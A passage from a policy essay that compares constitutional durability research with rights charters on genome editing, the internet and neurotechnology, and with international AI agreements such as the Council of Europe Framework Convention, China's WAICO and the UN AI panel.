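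Amendments were rare before about 1850, however, and common afterward, though the procedure stayed much the same, so something else must have caused the increase. Some scholars point to what *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* describes as shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. These attitudes may matter alongside the written rule, or even instead of it. Ginsburg and Melton developed this idea in 2015, and it undercuts the advice to drafters in their earlier work, because drafters can't write such attitudes into a constitution.

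Norway's constitution also lasted because of luck and individual choices. In the 1880s the king claimed an absolute veto over amendments, parliament impeached his ministers, and he gave in. In 1940 King Haakon VII told his cabinet that he would abdicate rather than appoint the Nazi collaborator Vidkun Quisling. Ginsburg and Melton think that if he had yielded, Norwegians might well have wanted a new constitution after the war.

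### Causes older than the text

Some later research examines causes that drafters can't control. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) added geography, ethnic and genetic diversity, and historical legacies to the survival model for 1879 to 2005, and found that these factors affect the risk of failure beyond the effects of design. Reverse causation is much less of a worry because a constitution cannot change a country's climate or colonial past. But many different chains of events could link such remote factors to a particular collapse, and the factors are of little use to drafters except as a warning about the limits of design.

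Gabriel Negretto's *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2012) gives a more political explanation, based on Latin America. It argues that countries tend to replace a constitution when crises are frequent, when nobody can amend or reinterpret it, or when it concentrates power. The last condition is a useful addition because the losers under a winner-take-all constitution have a reason to replace it as soon as they win.

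### Participation and written rights

Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied whether public participation in making a constitution leads to more democracy, rather than whether it makes the constitution last. Their 2015 study covered 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. Democracy levels rose afterward in 62 countries and stayed the same or fell in 70. They scored how open the drafting, debating and ratifying stages were. Openness during drafting was associated with more democracy later, and a referendum at the end much less so. They concluded that reformers should involve the public early, because a final vote can't repair a text written by a closed group.

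A government that invites citizens to draft is usually already opening up, and that shift could produce both the participation and the later democracy. The study includes controls for this, but countries were not randomly assigned to open or closed drafting. It also covers only constitutions that took effect, and data of this kind would omit Iceland's 2011 draft and Chile's 2022 draft. If unusually open drafting makes rejection more likely, comparing only the constitutions that took effect will make openness look better than it is. The data on how long constitutions last also omit rejected drafts.

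In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used cross-country comparisons of written rights and later government conduct, along with case studies, to examine whether constitutional rights change what governments do. Rights that people exercise through organizations, such as forming unions, political parties and religious groups, were associated with better government practice. Individual rights, such as free speech and protection from torture, mostly were not. Their explanation is that a union has members, money and lawyers and will fight for its own existence, whereas a person tortured by the police is usually alone. In Weingast's terms, an organization has already solved the problem of getting people to resist together.

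Here too the causation may run backward, because strong unions can get union rights into a constitution and would have protected themselves without those rights. And since nearly every constitution now promises free speech, there are few countries without that promise to compare. The result still agrees with Albert, Barak-Corren and colleagues' *Which Constitutional Provisions Are Most Important?* (2024), a later survey in which twelve scholars rated 340 kinds of provision by how much they affect government. The amendment procedure, the secret ballot, electoral commissions and the structure of the executive ranked highest, and almost none of the top provisions were rights. But Elkins, Ginsburg, Chilton and Versteeg were among the twelve, so the ratings are hardly independent of their research. The group also concedes that it may be "collectively completely wrong".

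### Jefferson's nineteen years

Drafters may not want their text to last. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison from Paris on 6 September 1789 that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, so a generation may use it but may not burden those who come next. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality table, he calculated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to nineteen years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after that time, and that enforcing it longer "is an act of force and not of right".

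Jefferson's figure matches the modern life expectancy of constitutions by coincidence. He was calculating when constitutions ought to end, and because people now live longer, his method would probably give a term of thirty years or more today.

He anticipated the reply that later generations can repeal what they dislike. He wrote that repeal is no substitute for expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct the majority. In the parliament described earlier, 34 of the 100 members could block the repeal of an outdated clause. If the clause expired automatically, those members would have to win enough votes to renew it.

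Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that the obstacles that block a repeal would also block a renewal, so a country might reach the end of its nineteenth year with no government at all. If renewal also took a two-thirds vote, the same 34 members could threaten to let the whole constitution lapse unless they got their way. Madison argued that regular expiry would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and that property would lose value as each deadline approached. Frequent revision would also deprive the government of the respect that comes with age, which he thought useful even to the most rational government. He noted that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that the Americans had borrowed for their revolution mainly for the benefit of posterity.

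Madison's deepest objection concerned consent. Jefferson held that only the living can bind themselves, but a majority vote binds the minority, who did not agree. Madison answered that people accept majority rule tacitly, by not objecting, and that they can accept an old constitution in the same way. Jefferson's plan also needs tacit consent, because by the day a constitution expired, half of the adults living under it would have been too young to vote on it when it was adopted. Madison's argument was stronger in practice. But tacit consent means little where people have no realistic way to object, and Madison admitted that the doctrine was dangerous and that good government had to keep it in check.

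Modern data weakly support Madison. In the 2007 figures, foreign investment averaged $1.54 billion a year in countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years and $0.38 billion in the others. Stable democracies also tend to have lasting constitutions, and France is one of the few that have replaced theirs repeatedly. But wealth and peace may explain why some constitutions last, since rich, peaceful countries have less reason to change them. The researchers decline to draw causal conclusions, and the book also reports some benefits from periodic replacement. If respect for a constitution does grow with age, it grows slowly, because the 2007 estimates show that a constitution's risk of ending stays fairly high until it is nearly fifty years old.

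### The three factors and the historical cases

Of the texts in the earlier sections, only the American, French and South African constitutions meet the study's definition of a national constitution that took effect. The study's three factors therefore apply only roughly to the rest, and the ratings below are judgments.

| Text | Inclusion | Flexibility | Specificity | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
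| Magna Carta, 1215 | Rebels and a coerced king | None | High | Annulled in ten weeks |
| Magna Carta, 1225 | King, bishops and barons, for a price | High: reinterpretation and later statutes | High | Partly in force |
| English Bill of Rights, 1689 | Elected convention and a willing king | High: ordinary statute | Low | In force |
| United States, 1787 | Closed convention, then elected state conventions | Low by amendment, high through courts | Low | In force |
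| French Declaration, 1789 | Elected assembly | High through courts, since 1971 | Low | In force |
| France, 1791 | The same assembly and a coerced king | None for a decade | Medium | Dead within a year |
| International Labour Organization, 1919 | Governments drafted; unions and employers gained votes | Low for its constitution, high through new conventions | High | In force |
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | Governments, after lobbying by campaigners | Reinterpretation only | Low | Still cited |
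| South Africa, 1996 | Both sides of the conflict, then an elected assembly | Medium | High | In force for nearly 30 years |
| Iceland, 2011, and Chile, 2022 | The public, without those who could stop the text | Never tested | Medium and high | Never in force |

Specificity has the weakest support in these cases. Four of the texts still in use are short, and Chile's first draft failed despite its length. Short declarations may last because they require so little, in which case their survival is not much of an achievement. The support for flexibility is much stronger, though the surviving texts mostly changed through courts or through new laws passed around them, and seldom through formal amendment. The French constitution of 1791 is the clearest case in the theory's favor.

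Inclusion best explains how long constitutions last, but only if it means including the people who have the power to destroy the text. The king had a reason to accept the Magna Carta of 1225 but very little reason to accept the 1215 version, and South Africa, Iceland and Chile fit the same pattern. Wide participation is different from the consent of the powerful, and the survival studies measure neither well. Including the powerful also doesn't make a text fair. The American constitution has outlived every other, but it rested partly on the bargain over slavery.

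## Charters written for genetics, the internet and neurotechnology

Since the 1990s, governments and campaigners have also written charters of rights for dealing with a single technology, often before that technology has done much harm. Scientists and companies, as well as kings and parliaments, can defeat such a charter. A scientist can run a forbidden experiment in a country that never signed it, and a company can redesign its product before a legislature has agreed on a definition.

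### Two texts on the genome

Two organizations finished texts on human genetics in 1997, before anyone could edit the genes of a human embryo with any precision. Scientists were already sequencing the human genome, and in February of that year a Scottish laboratory announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of any descendants. Doctors may edit a sick child's blood cells, because the child cannot pass the change on, but they may not edit an embryo and start a pregnancy with it. States that ratify the convention must set penalties for violations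 in their own law.

UNESCO wrote the other text. In *The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, Mayor (2003) recalls that in 1992, when he ran the agency, he set up a bioethics committee to draft it. Schennach (2023), in *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, says the subject was so contentious that a binding convention soon looked impossible. UNESCO settled for a declaration, as the UN had in 1948. Its member states adopted the text by acclamation on 11 November 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the next year.

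UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". It gives people rights to consent to genetic research, to decide whether they want to know their test results, and to be free from genetic discrimination. Under Article 11, states shall not permit reproductive cloning. The declaration mentions heritable changes only once, in Article 24, which gives UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee the continuing task of identifying practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions". Whether such interventions are contrary to human dignity was the hardest question, and leaving it open made a unanimous vote easier to get.

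### Who stayed out of Oviedo

By 14 November 2025, 31 countries had ratified the Oviedo Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine had signed but not ratified. Germany, Britain and Russia had never signed, nor had the United States, Canada, Japan or Australia, which were free to join.

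Germany and Britain stayed out for nearly opposite reasons. German critics thought the treaty too permissive because it allows some research on people who cannot consent. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* notes, however, that most German ethicists and lawyers reject the more sweeping attacks. British governments found the treaty too strict because it forbids creating embryos for research, which British law allows under license. Because the treaty was binding, it had to take a position on both questions, and each position kept out a large country with a strong biotechnology industry.

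Unlike an ILO convention, the treaty lets a state opt out of a clause that conflicts with a law it already has. Armenia did this in 2025 so that families with three children of the same sex could still choose the sex of the next. Six countries have made such reservations, mostly about transplants, and none concerns the ban on heritable changes.

### The births in China

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third child was probably born in 2019.

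China had joined in adopting UNESCO's declaration by acclamation in 1997, but the declaration did not forbid what He Jiankui had done. He may well have broken its rules on consent and on assessing risks beforehand, but those rules carried no penalty. The Oviedo Convention forbade it, but China was not a party. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee responded by repeating a statement it had first adopted in 2015, which appears in *Ethics and human rights must guide any use of genome editing technologies*.

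A court in Shenzhen convicted He under the ordinary ban on practicing medicine without a license and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (*Human genome editing*). A qualified doctor might have escaped that charge, but *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that China's criminal law now prohibits implanting edited embryos in people or animals.

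The norm against heritable editing has spread well beyond the countries that ratified the Oviedo Convention. A 2020 survey found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, including five that allowed exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. At least 40 of the 75 had not ratified the convention, so ratification cannot explain their bans. The treaty's own effect is hard to detect, because no edited births have been reported in the countries that ratified it or in Germany and Britain, which have not ratified it but have their own bans.

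The Oviedo Convention may matter more if the technique becomes safe. Scientific opinion has already softened. Zou and colleagues note that in 2021 the main professional society for stem cell research reclassified heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". Schennach wants to keep the ban even if editing becomes safe, because he thinks it crosses an ethical line and could lead to discrimination against people whose genes are seen as undesirable. He concedes that in very rare cases editing might be a couple's only way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Their situation is the best argument against a permanent ban, and Article 13 makes no exception for it. The Council of Europe re-examined the article and in 2022 confirmed, without changing its wording, that it also covers research.

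*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its main obstacle is a clause in the American budget that stops the drug regulator from considering trials of embryo editing. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so the company needs Congress to let it lapse only once. A company in France, which has ratified the Oviedo Convention, would also need its government to amend the treaty or leave it. A government can leave with only three months' notice, but it would have to do so publicly.

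### Bills of rights for the internet

The internet has attracted far more drafters than genetics, and most of them had no power to make law. *Towards Digital Constitutionalism* (Gill, Redeker and Gasser, 2015) covers thirty attempts at an internet bill of rights, and an expanded version appeared in a communications journal in 2018. The study excludes rules that governed only one organization, such as a company's terms of service. Campaign groups, international organizations and legislators were among those who wrote the thirty texts. The texts regularly covered privacy and free expression, and other common subjects were access to the network, limits on state power, open technical standards and the public's part in running the internet.

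Gill and colleagues treat these texts as one "proto-constitutional" conversation, which they call digital constitutionalism. The name is generous, since most of the documents were not binding, but drafters did borrow from one another, and by 2015 some of the principles were becoming law. Redeker, in *Towards a European Constitution*, gives campaigners such as the Association for Progressive Communications much of the credit for the early texts. The association published an internet rights charter around the time of the UN's internet summits of 2003 and 2005.

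### Brazil's Marco Civil

Brazil turned a bill of rights for internet users into binding law. In 2008 its Senate passed a cybercrime bill that critics feared would criminalize file sharing. Campaigners asked for a law on users' rights first. In October 2009 the Ministry of Justice and a law school in Rio de Janeiro opened an online consultation. It covered principles first and then a draft, and received more than 2,000 comments.

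The comments changed at least one important rule. Under the draft, a website that didn't remove material after a complaint could have been held liable for it. People objected that anyone could then silence a critic by sending a letter. The ministry rewrote the clause so that a site would generally be liable for what its users posted only if it ignored a court order.

Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet reached Congress as a bill in 2011 and stalled there. Phone companies opposed its net neutrality rule, which requires network operators to treat all traffic alike. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the United States had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She declared the bill urgent, which held up other business in the lower house until it voted on the bill. To get the votes, her government dropped a plan to make foreign companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil.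 The final text also requires internet providers to keep connection records for a year, which the police wanted and privacy campaigners opposed. Rousseff signed the bill into law on 23 April 2014.

Iceland's draft constitution also came out of an online consultation, but then stalled in parliament. Brazil's bill needed only ordinary majorities and had a sponsor in government, and a scandal revived it before public interest faded.

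The Marco Civil is ordinary legislation, though Brazilians often call it a constitution for the internet. Its first famous use came in 2015 and 2016, when judges relied on it to suspend WhatsApp across the country because the company had not handed over data for criminal investigations. The suspensions cut off millions of the people the law was supposed to protect, but higher courts lifted each one within about a day.

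Its lower rank became obvious in June 2025, when Brazil's Supreme Court reviewed it under the country's constitution. By eight votes to three, the judges held that the court-order clause gave people too little protection from harmful content. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful posts if they ignore a complaint, though defamation still requires a court order. The ruling largely undid the change that the public had won in the consultation. The judges may have been right, since the platforms of 2025 were far larger than those of 2010 and chose much of what their users saw.

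### Drafting with companies in the room

Rousseff signed the law in São Paulo at the opening of NETmundial, a two-day meeting on how to govern the internet. Governments, companies, campaigners and engineers from nearly a hundred countries took part on formally equal terms. Each group had its own microphone, and speakers took turns. Before the meeting, the organizers had collected proposals and more than a thousand comments on a draft.

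NETmundial's weakness was that it had no voting rule, unlike the ILO, where a united employers' group can be outvoted. In São Paulo the chairs looked for "rough consensus", so any group that objected strongly enough could get a clause softened or postponed. Net neutrality, which Brazil had just made law, was put on a list of topics for further discussion. Campaigners complained that the passage on mass surveillance was weak, even though the Snowden leaks had prompted the meeting. Russia and Cuba still objected to the result, and India held back its approval.

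The final statement was not binding, but it showed that such a mixed group could finish a text in two days. A second meeting in 2024 produced guidelines for running this kind of process.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, launched the Contract for the Web in November 2019 through his World Wide Web Foundation and asked companies to sign it. Companies, governments and campaign groups had spent a year drafting it. It had nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens. Companies, for example, were to respect people's privacy and personal data. Google, Facebook and Microsoft backed it, as did the governments of France, Germany and Ghana.

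Signing the contract required little of companies. Four days before the launch, Amnesty International had published a report calling the business model of Google and Facebook a threat to human rights, and neither company had to change that model to join. The only sanction was that the foundation could remove a backer that failed to show progress, which it seems never to have done to a large company. The foundation, which alone was responsible for checking on signatories, closed in September 2024, and no other body took over that job. Its founders said that many other groups now worked on access to the web, and Berners-Lee turned to a technical project to give people control of their data.

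### Chile's brain clause

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system, from implants for paralyzed patients to headsets that anyone can buy. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, has campaigned since 2017 for "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy, personal identity and free will. Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator, became his ally.

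In October 2020 Girardi and four other senators, from both left and right, proposed a constitutional amendment, which the Diario Oficial de la República de Chile published as *Ley núm. 21.383* on 25 October 2021. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Ordinary legislation must set the conditions for using technology on people, with special protection for brain activity "and the information derived from it", as Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* translates it. Chileans later rejected two proposed replacement constitutions, so the amendment survived.

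Girardi, by then out of the Senate, became the first person to test the clause. The San Francisco company Emotiv had sold him an Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino describe the dispute in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. Girardi could not export his recordings from Emotiv's cloud without a paid account, and the company kept data for research after users closed their accounts. He argued that hackers could steal the recordings and that someone might later work out whose they were. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms, that he could withdraw his consent, and that it had anonymized its research data.

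The appeals court in Santiago ruled against Girardi. On 9 August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also told the health and customs authorities to make sure the device complied with Chilean law. According to SCJN (2025), a case summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, the Chilean judges found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy by selling a headset that the health authority had never evaluated.

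That reasoning looked weaker in 2024, when the health authority concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and so fell outside the authority's ordinary jurisdiction. Girardi got his data deleted, but no agency clearly supervises such headsets before someone sues. A bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026, more than four years after the amendment. A general data protection law that Chile passed in 2024 creates a new agency, which may provide some of the missing supervision.

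### Whether people need new rights

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues argue that data protection law alone cannot adequately protect brain data. It covers only data about an identifiable person, and a brain recording that is anonymous today may become identifiable later, as old tissue samples did once laboratories could read their DNA. Existing law also regulates each piece of data separately, while the danger comes from what software can infer by combining many pieces. Someone who consents to a test of concentration cannot know what a better program might find in the same recording ten years later. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues acknowledge that reading a person's thoughts or intentions is still mostly confined to science fiction or early experiments.

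Critics reply that existing rights already cover these harms. Chile's constitution protected mental integrity and privacy long before 2021, and the Supreme Court relied on both. Alejandra Zúñiga Fajuri, a Chilean law professor, doubts that Chile needed a new category. Padilla Parga argues in *Derecho del trabajo* that labor law already protects the same interests in the workplace. Even Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues concede that the Court could have classed brain recordings as sensitive personal data, much as European lawyers did with genetic data before any statute mentioned it.

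The critics have the better argument on the Emotiv case, because an older privacy clause could have supported the same order. The argument for a new provision is stronger for inferences, such as a stress or attention score that a program calculates from the signal. The amendment protects information derived from brain activity, and Congress cannot remove that protection by an ordinary vote. But the amendment leaves the rules to legislation that Congress has not passed. Colorado and California took a shorter route in 2024 by adding neural data to their existing privacy statutes.

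UNESCO returned to the declaration-first approach for neurotechnology. In November 2025 its member states adopted a recommendation that 24 experts had drafted, then revised after receiving more than 8,000 comments. It mostly applies existing human rights to the brain instead of announcing new ones. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy, advises against using neurotechnology on healthy children, and warns employers against using it to monitor workers.

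The recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to submit it to its competent authorities within a year, much as ILO members must do with a new convention. The genome declaration carried no such duty. The deadline passed in November 2026. The United States, where Emotiv and the implant company Neuralink are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December.

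## AI agreements between states

The Council of Europe wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United Nations created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI in 2025, and China founded an AI organization in Shanghai in July 2026. By December 2026, none of these efforts had brought a binding rule on AI into force.

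### Observers outside the room

Delegates from the Council's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries negotiated the Framework Convention, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The 11 other countries included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, but not China. Russia took no part because the Council had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

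The Council of Europe notes that companies, campaign groups and academics contributed as observers, which meant they could speak but not vote. The news site Euractiv reported that in January 2023 the negotiating committee moved the drafting into a group open only to prospective parties. The United States had requested the change because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still comment when the group's text came back to the full committee.

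Elster recommends a similar mix of closed and open sessions, and the delegates probably did bargain more freely. But unlike employers and unions at the ILO, these observers had no votes they could use to undo a bargain in the full committee. The treaty binds companies less firmly than governments, though campaigners had wanted it to bind both equally.

### What a government promises

A framework convention sets general goals and lets each government choose the laws and policies to meet them. The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) contains the full text of one such convention.

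If a benefits office uses software to refuse a claim, Article 14 requires the government to make sure the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects someone's rights. The official commentary suggests these could include human review, but the treaty does not require it and sets no deadline. The ILO's platform convention is slightly stronger on this point because it requires "appropriate human involvement".

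Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems, consider whether to ban certain uses, and try to ensure people know when they are dealing with a machine. They report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. The other parties discuss the reports, but no court hears complaints under the treaty. People in the Council's member states can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for breaking the older human rights convention.

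The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the draft was so general and largely declarative that governments would apply it in different ways. The criticism seems fair, since a claimant and a government could argue for years about whether a safeguard is "effective".

### Companies, spies and laboratories

Article 3 applies the treaty directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a benefits office buys its software from a contractor, the treaty covers the contractor too. For other private companies, such as a bank that uses the same software to refuse a loan, the government has to "address risks and impacts" but chooses how. In a formal declaration, it commits either to apply the treaty's main duties to these companies or to take "other appropriate measures", and it can change this declaration at any time.

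Only three signatories have made declarations about private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's main duties to them. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, a 2024 law that covers companies selling or using AI in Europe, wherever they are based. The treaty's principles will therefore cover American frontier developers' European business even if the United States never ratifies it.

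The option exists largely because the United States and several of its allies opposed binding companies directly. Defenders can point out that a stricter treaty might have driven those governments away. The ILO's founders made a comparable concession to the Americans in 1919, but the United States did not join for fifteen years, and it has not ratified the AI treaty.

National security has a wider exemption. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defense falls outside the treaty altogether. The treaty covers a police force that scans faces at a demonstration, for example, but may not cover an intelligence agency that does the same. No court can rule on what counts as national security, so each government in effect decides.

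The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy. This exclusion is sensible for a university experiment, but it leaves open whether a powerful model that only a frontier developer's own staff can use counts as "made available". If it doesn't, the treaty would not cover some of the decisions that matter most for transformative AI.

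### One ratification out of five

The convention is not in force as of December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe, but in late October the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Even if four more governments had ratified by the end of October, the treaty could not take effect before February 2027.

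The European Parliament approved the EU's participation in the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU's 27 countries have not signed separately, so together they count as one ratification, and it does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members because the EU is not a member. Unless some of the 27 join in their own right, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine.

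According to a Council of Europe leaflet, all G7 members have signed the AI treaty, but this is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. The treaty's delay in coming into force is not unusual, since the Oviedo Convention took 32 months and the AI treaty has been open for signature for 27.

### The Shanghai organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Pacific economies. Armenpress reported that he said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN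 Charter.

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founding members, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. More countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, China became the first to ratify. Its foreign ministry then counted 38 founding members and was still working to get the organization running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

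The agreement has provisions on functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). The report does not explain how members will vote, which organs will govern, how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force, or whether companies will have a formal role. Rules on these matters determined who had power in the ILO, so without them it is hard to judge how much influence a small member will have.

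According to the same report, the organization will train people, share technology, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's efforts on AI governance. The report calls it a "platform" and says membership will not unnecessarily restrict a country's AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that the organization will harmonize technical standards and support open-source AI. This work could bring companies customers and contracts without necessarily giving them a vote.

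### A voice for developing countries, or for China

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU all stayed out of China's new AI governance body. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* notes that India also stayed out, although it often presents itself as a leader of developing countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India belong instead to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*.

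At the conference where Xi announced the organization, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He added that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most developing countries took no part in drafting the Framework Convention, and few of them can build advanced AI themselves. According to Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research center in Beijing, China is offering 5,000 training places, which a government with few engineers may well find more useful than a list of principles.

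Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, as a further attraction because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, and costs much less to run than the top American models. Chatham House also thinks China wants to use developing countries' support to help set international rules.

China can gain this kind of influence without a voting majority, because switching becomes expensive once a country has trained its officials on Chinese systems, bought compatible equipment and adopted the matching technical standards. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption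 of Chinese-led standards by default. Shinan Hao, a Shanghai scholar quoted by Eco-Business, expects Chinese firms to gain a "first-mover advantage" in new markets and warns that this could increase friction.

In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments published by the Central European research institute CEIAS, one contributor regards the organization as a way for Beijing to promote its alternative to rights-based governance, and worries that Serbia's membership gives it legitimacy in Europe. Another doubts that it is best understood as a rule-making body. The second view fits the announced program better, since the program puts training, trade and standards first. The fear of dependence on China is reasonable, but open models partly address it, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever China later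 decides. Dependence on Chinese chips, cloud services or maintenance would be harder to escape. The organization has barely begun to operate, so it is too early to tell which view is right.

### Two bodies at the United Nations

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only nonmilitary uses of AI. Developing countries and the EU welcomed the resolution, according to *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025). Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, stressed that developing countries must participate fully and that the process must respect national sovereignty.

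The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publish an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Associated Press reported that the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, despite strong objections from the United States.

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners to compare policies and look for areas of agreement, but it cannot adopt a treaty or instruct a government. Its first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

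The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 for the Geneva meeting. In the United Nations summary, the experts promise to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. They say AI's potential benefits are enormous if people introduce it thoughtfully.

Such a report could make rights easier to agree on later, though it creates none itself. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. In Weingast's terms, shared evidence could help the parties recognize the same harm. But governments have not cut emissions as fast as they promised, despite decades of increasingly firm science.

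### Measured against a charter

None of these agreements is a foundational charter, though they fall short in different ways. The ratings below are judgments based on the published terms.

| | Rank above ordinary law | Inclusion | Entrenchment | Specificity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Possible inside the EU; varies elsewhere | 57 countries and the EU; observers without votes | Strong for the text, none for declarations on companies | Low | Reports to other governments |
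| Shanghai agreement | None claimed | 38 governments, mostly of developing countries | Not announced | Low | None announced |
| UN panel and Dialogue | None | Nearly all governments, with outside experts and groups | None; a new resolution could end them | No rules on AI | None |

The Framework Convention comes closest to a foundational charter of rights, and it may eventually outrank ordinary legislation in the EU. Treaties the EU has concluded bind its institutions, and its Court of Justice ranks them above ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. Once the convention is in force, EU lawmakers could not lawfully contradict it unless the EU first withdrew, which takes only about three months' notice. But the Court will generally strike down a law for breaching a treaty only if the treaty's rule is clear and unconditional, so a promise to take "appropriate" measures will seldom be enough.

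The convention's broad principles are very hard to change, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. But any government can revise its own declaration on private companies at any time, even though private companies build most of the frontier models.

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and none of the three efforts has the firm support of both governments. The United States has signed but not ratified the Framework Convention, has not joined the Shanghai organization, and opposed the UN panel. China did not help negotiate the convention and could join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. Georgia, which has no frontier developer, has signed both the Framework Convention and the Shanghai agreement.

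## AI accords with companies and a declaration without them, 2026

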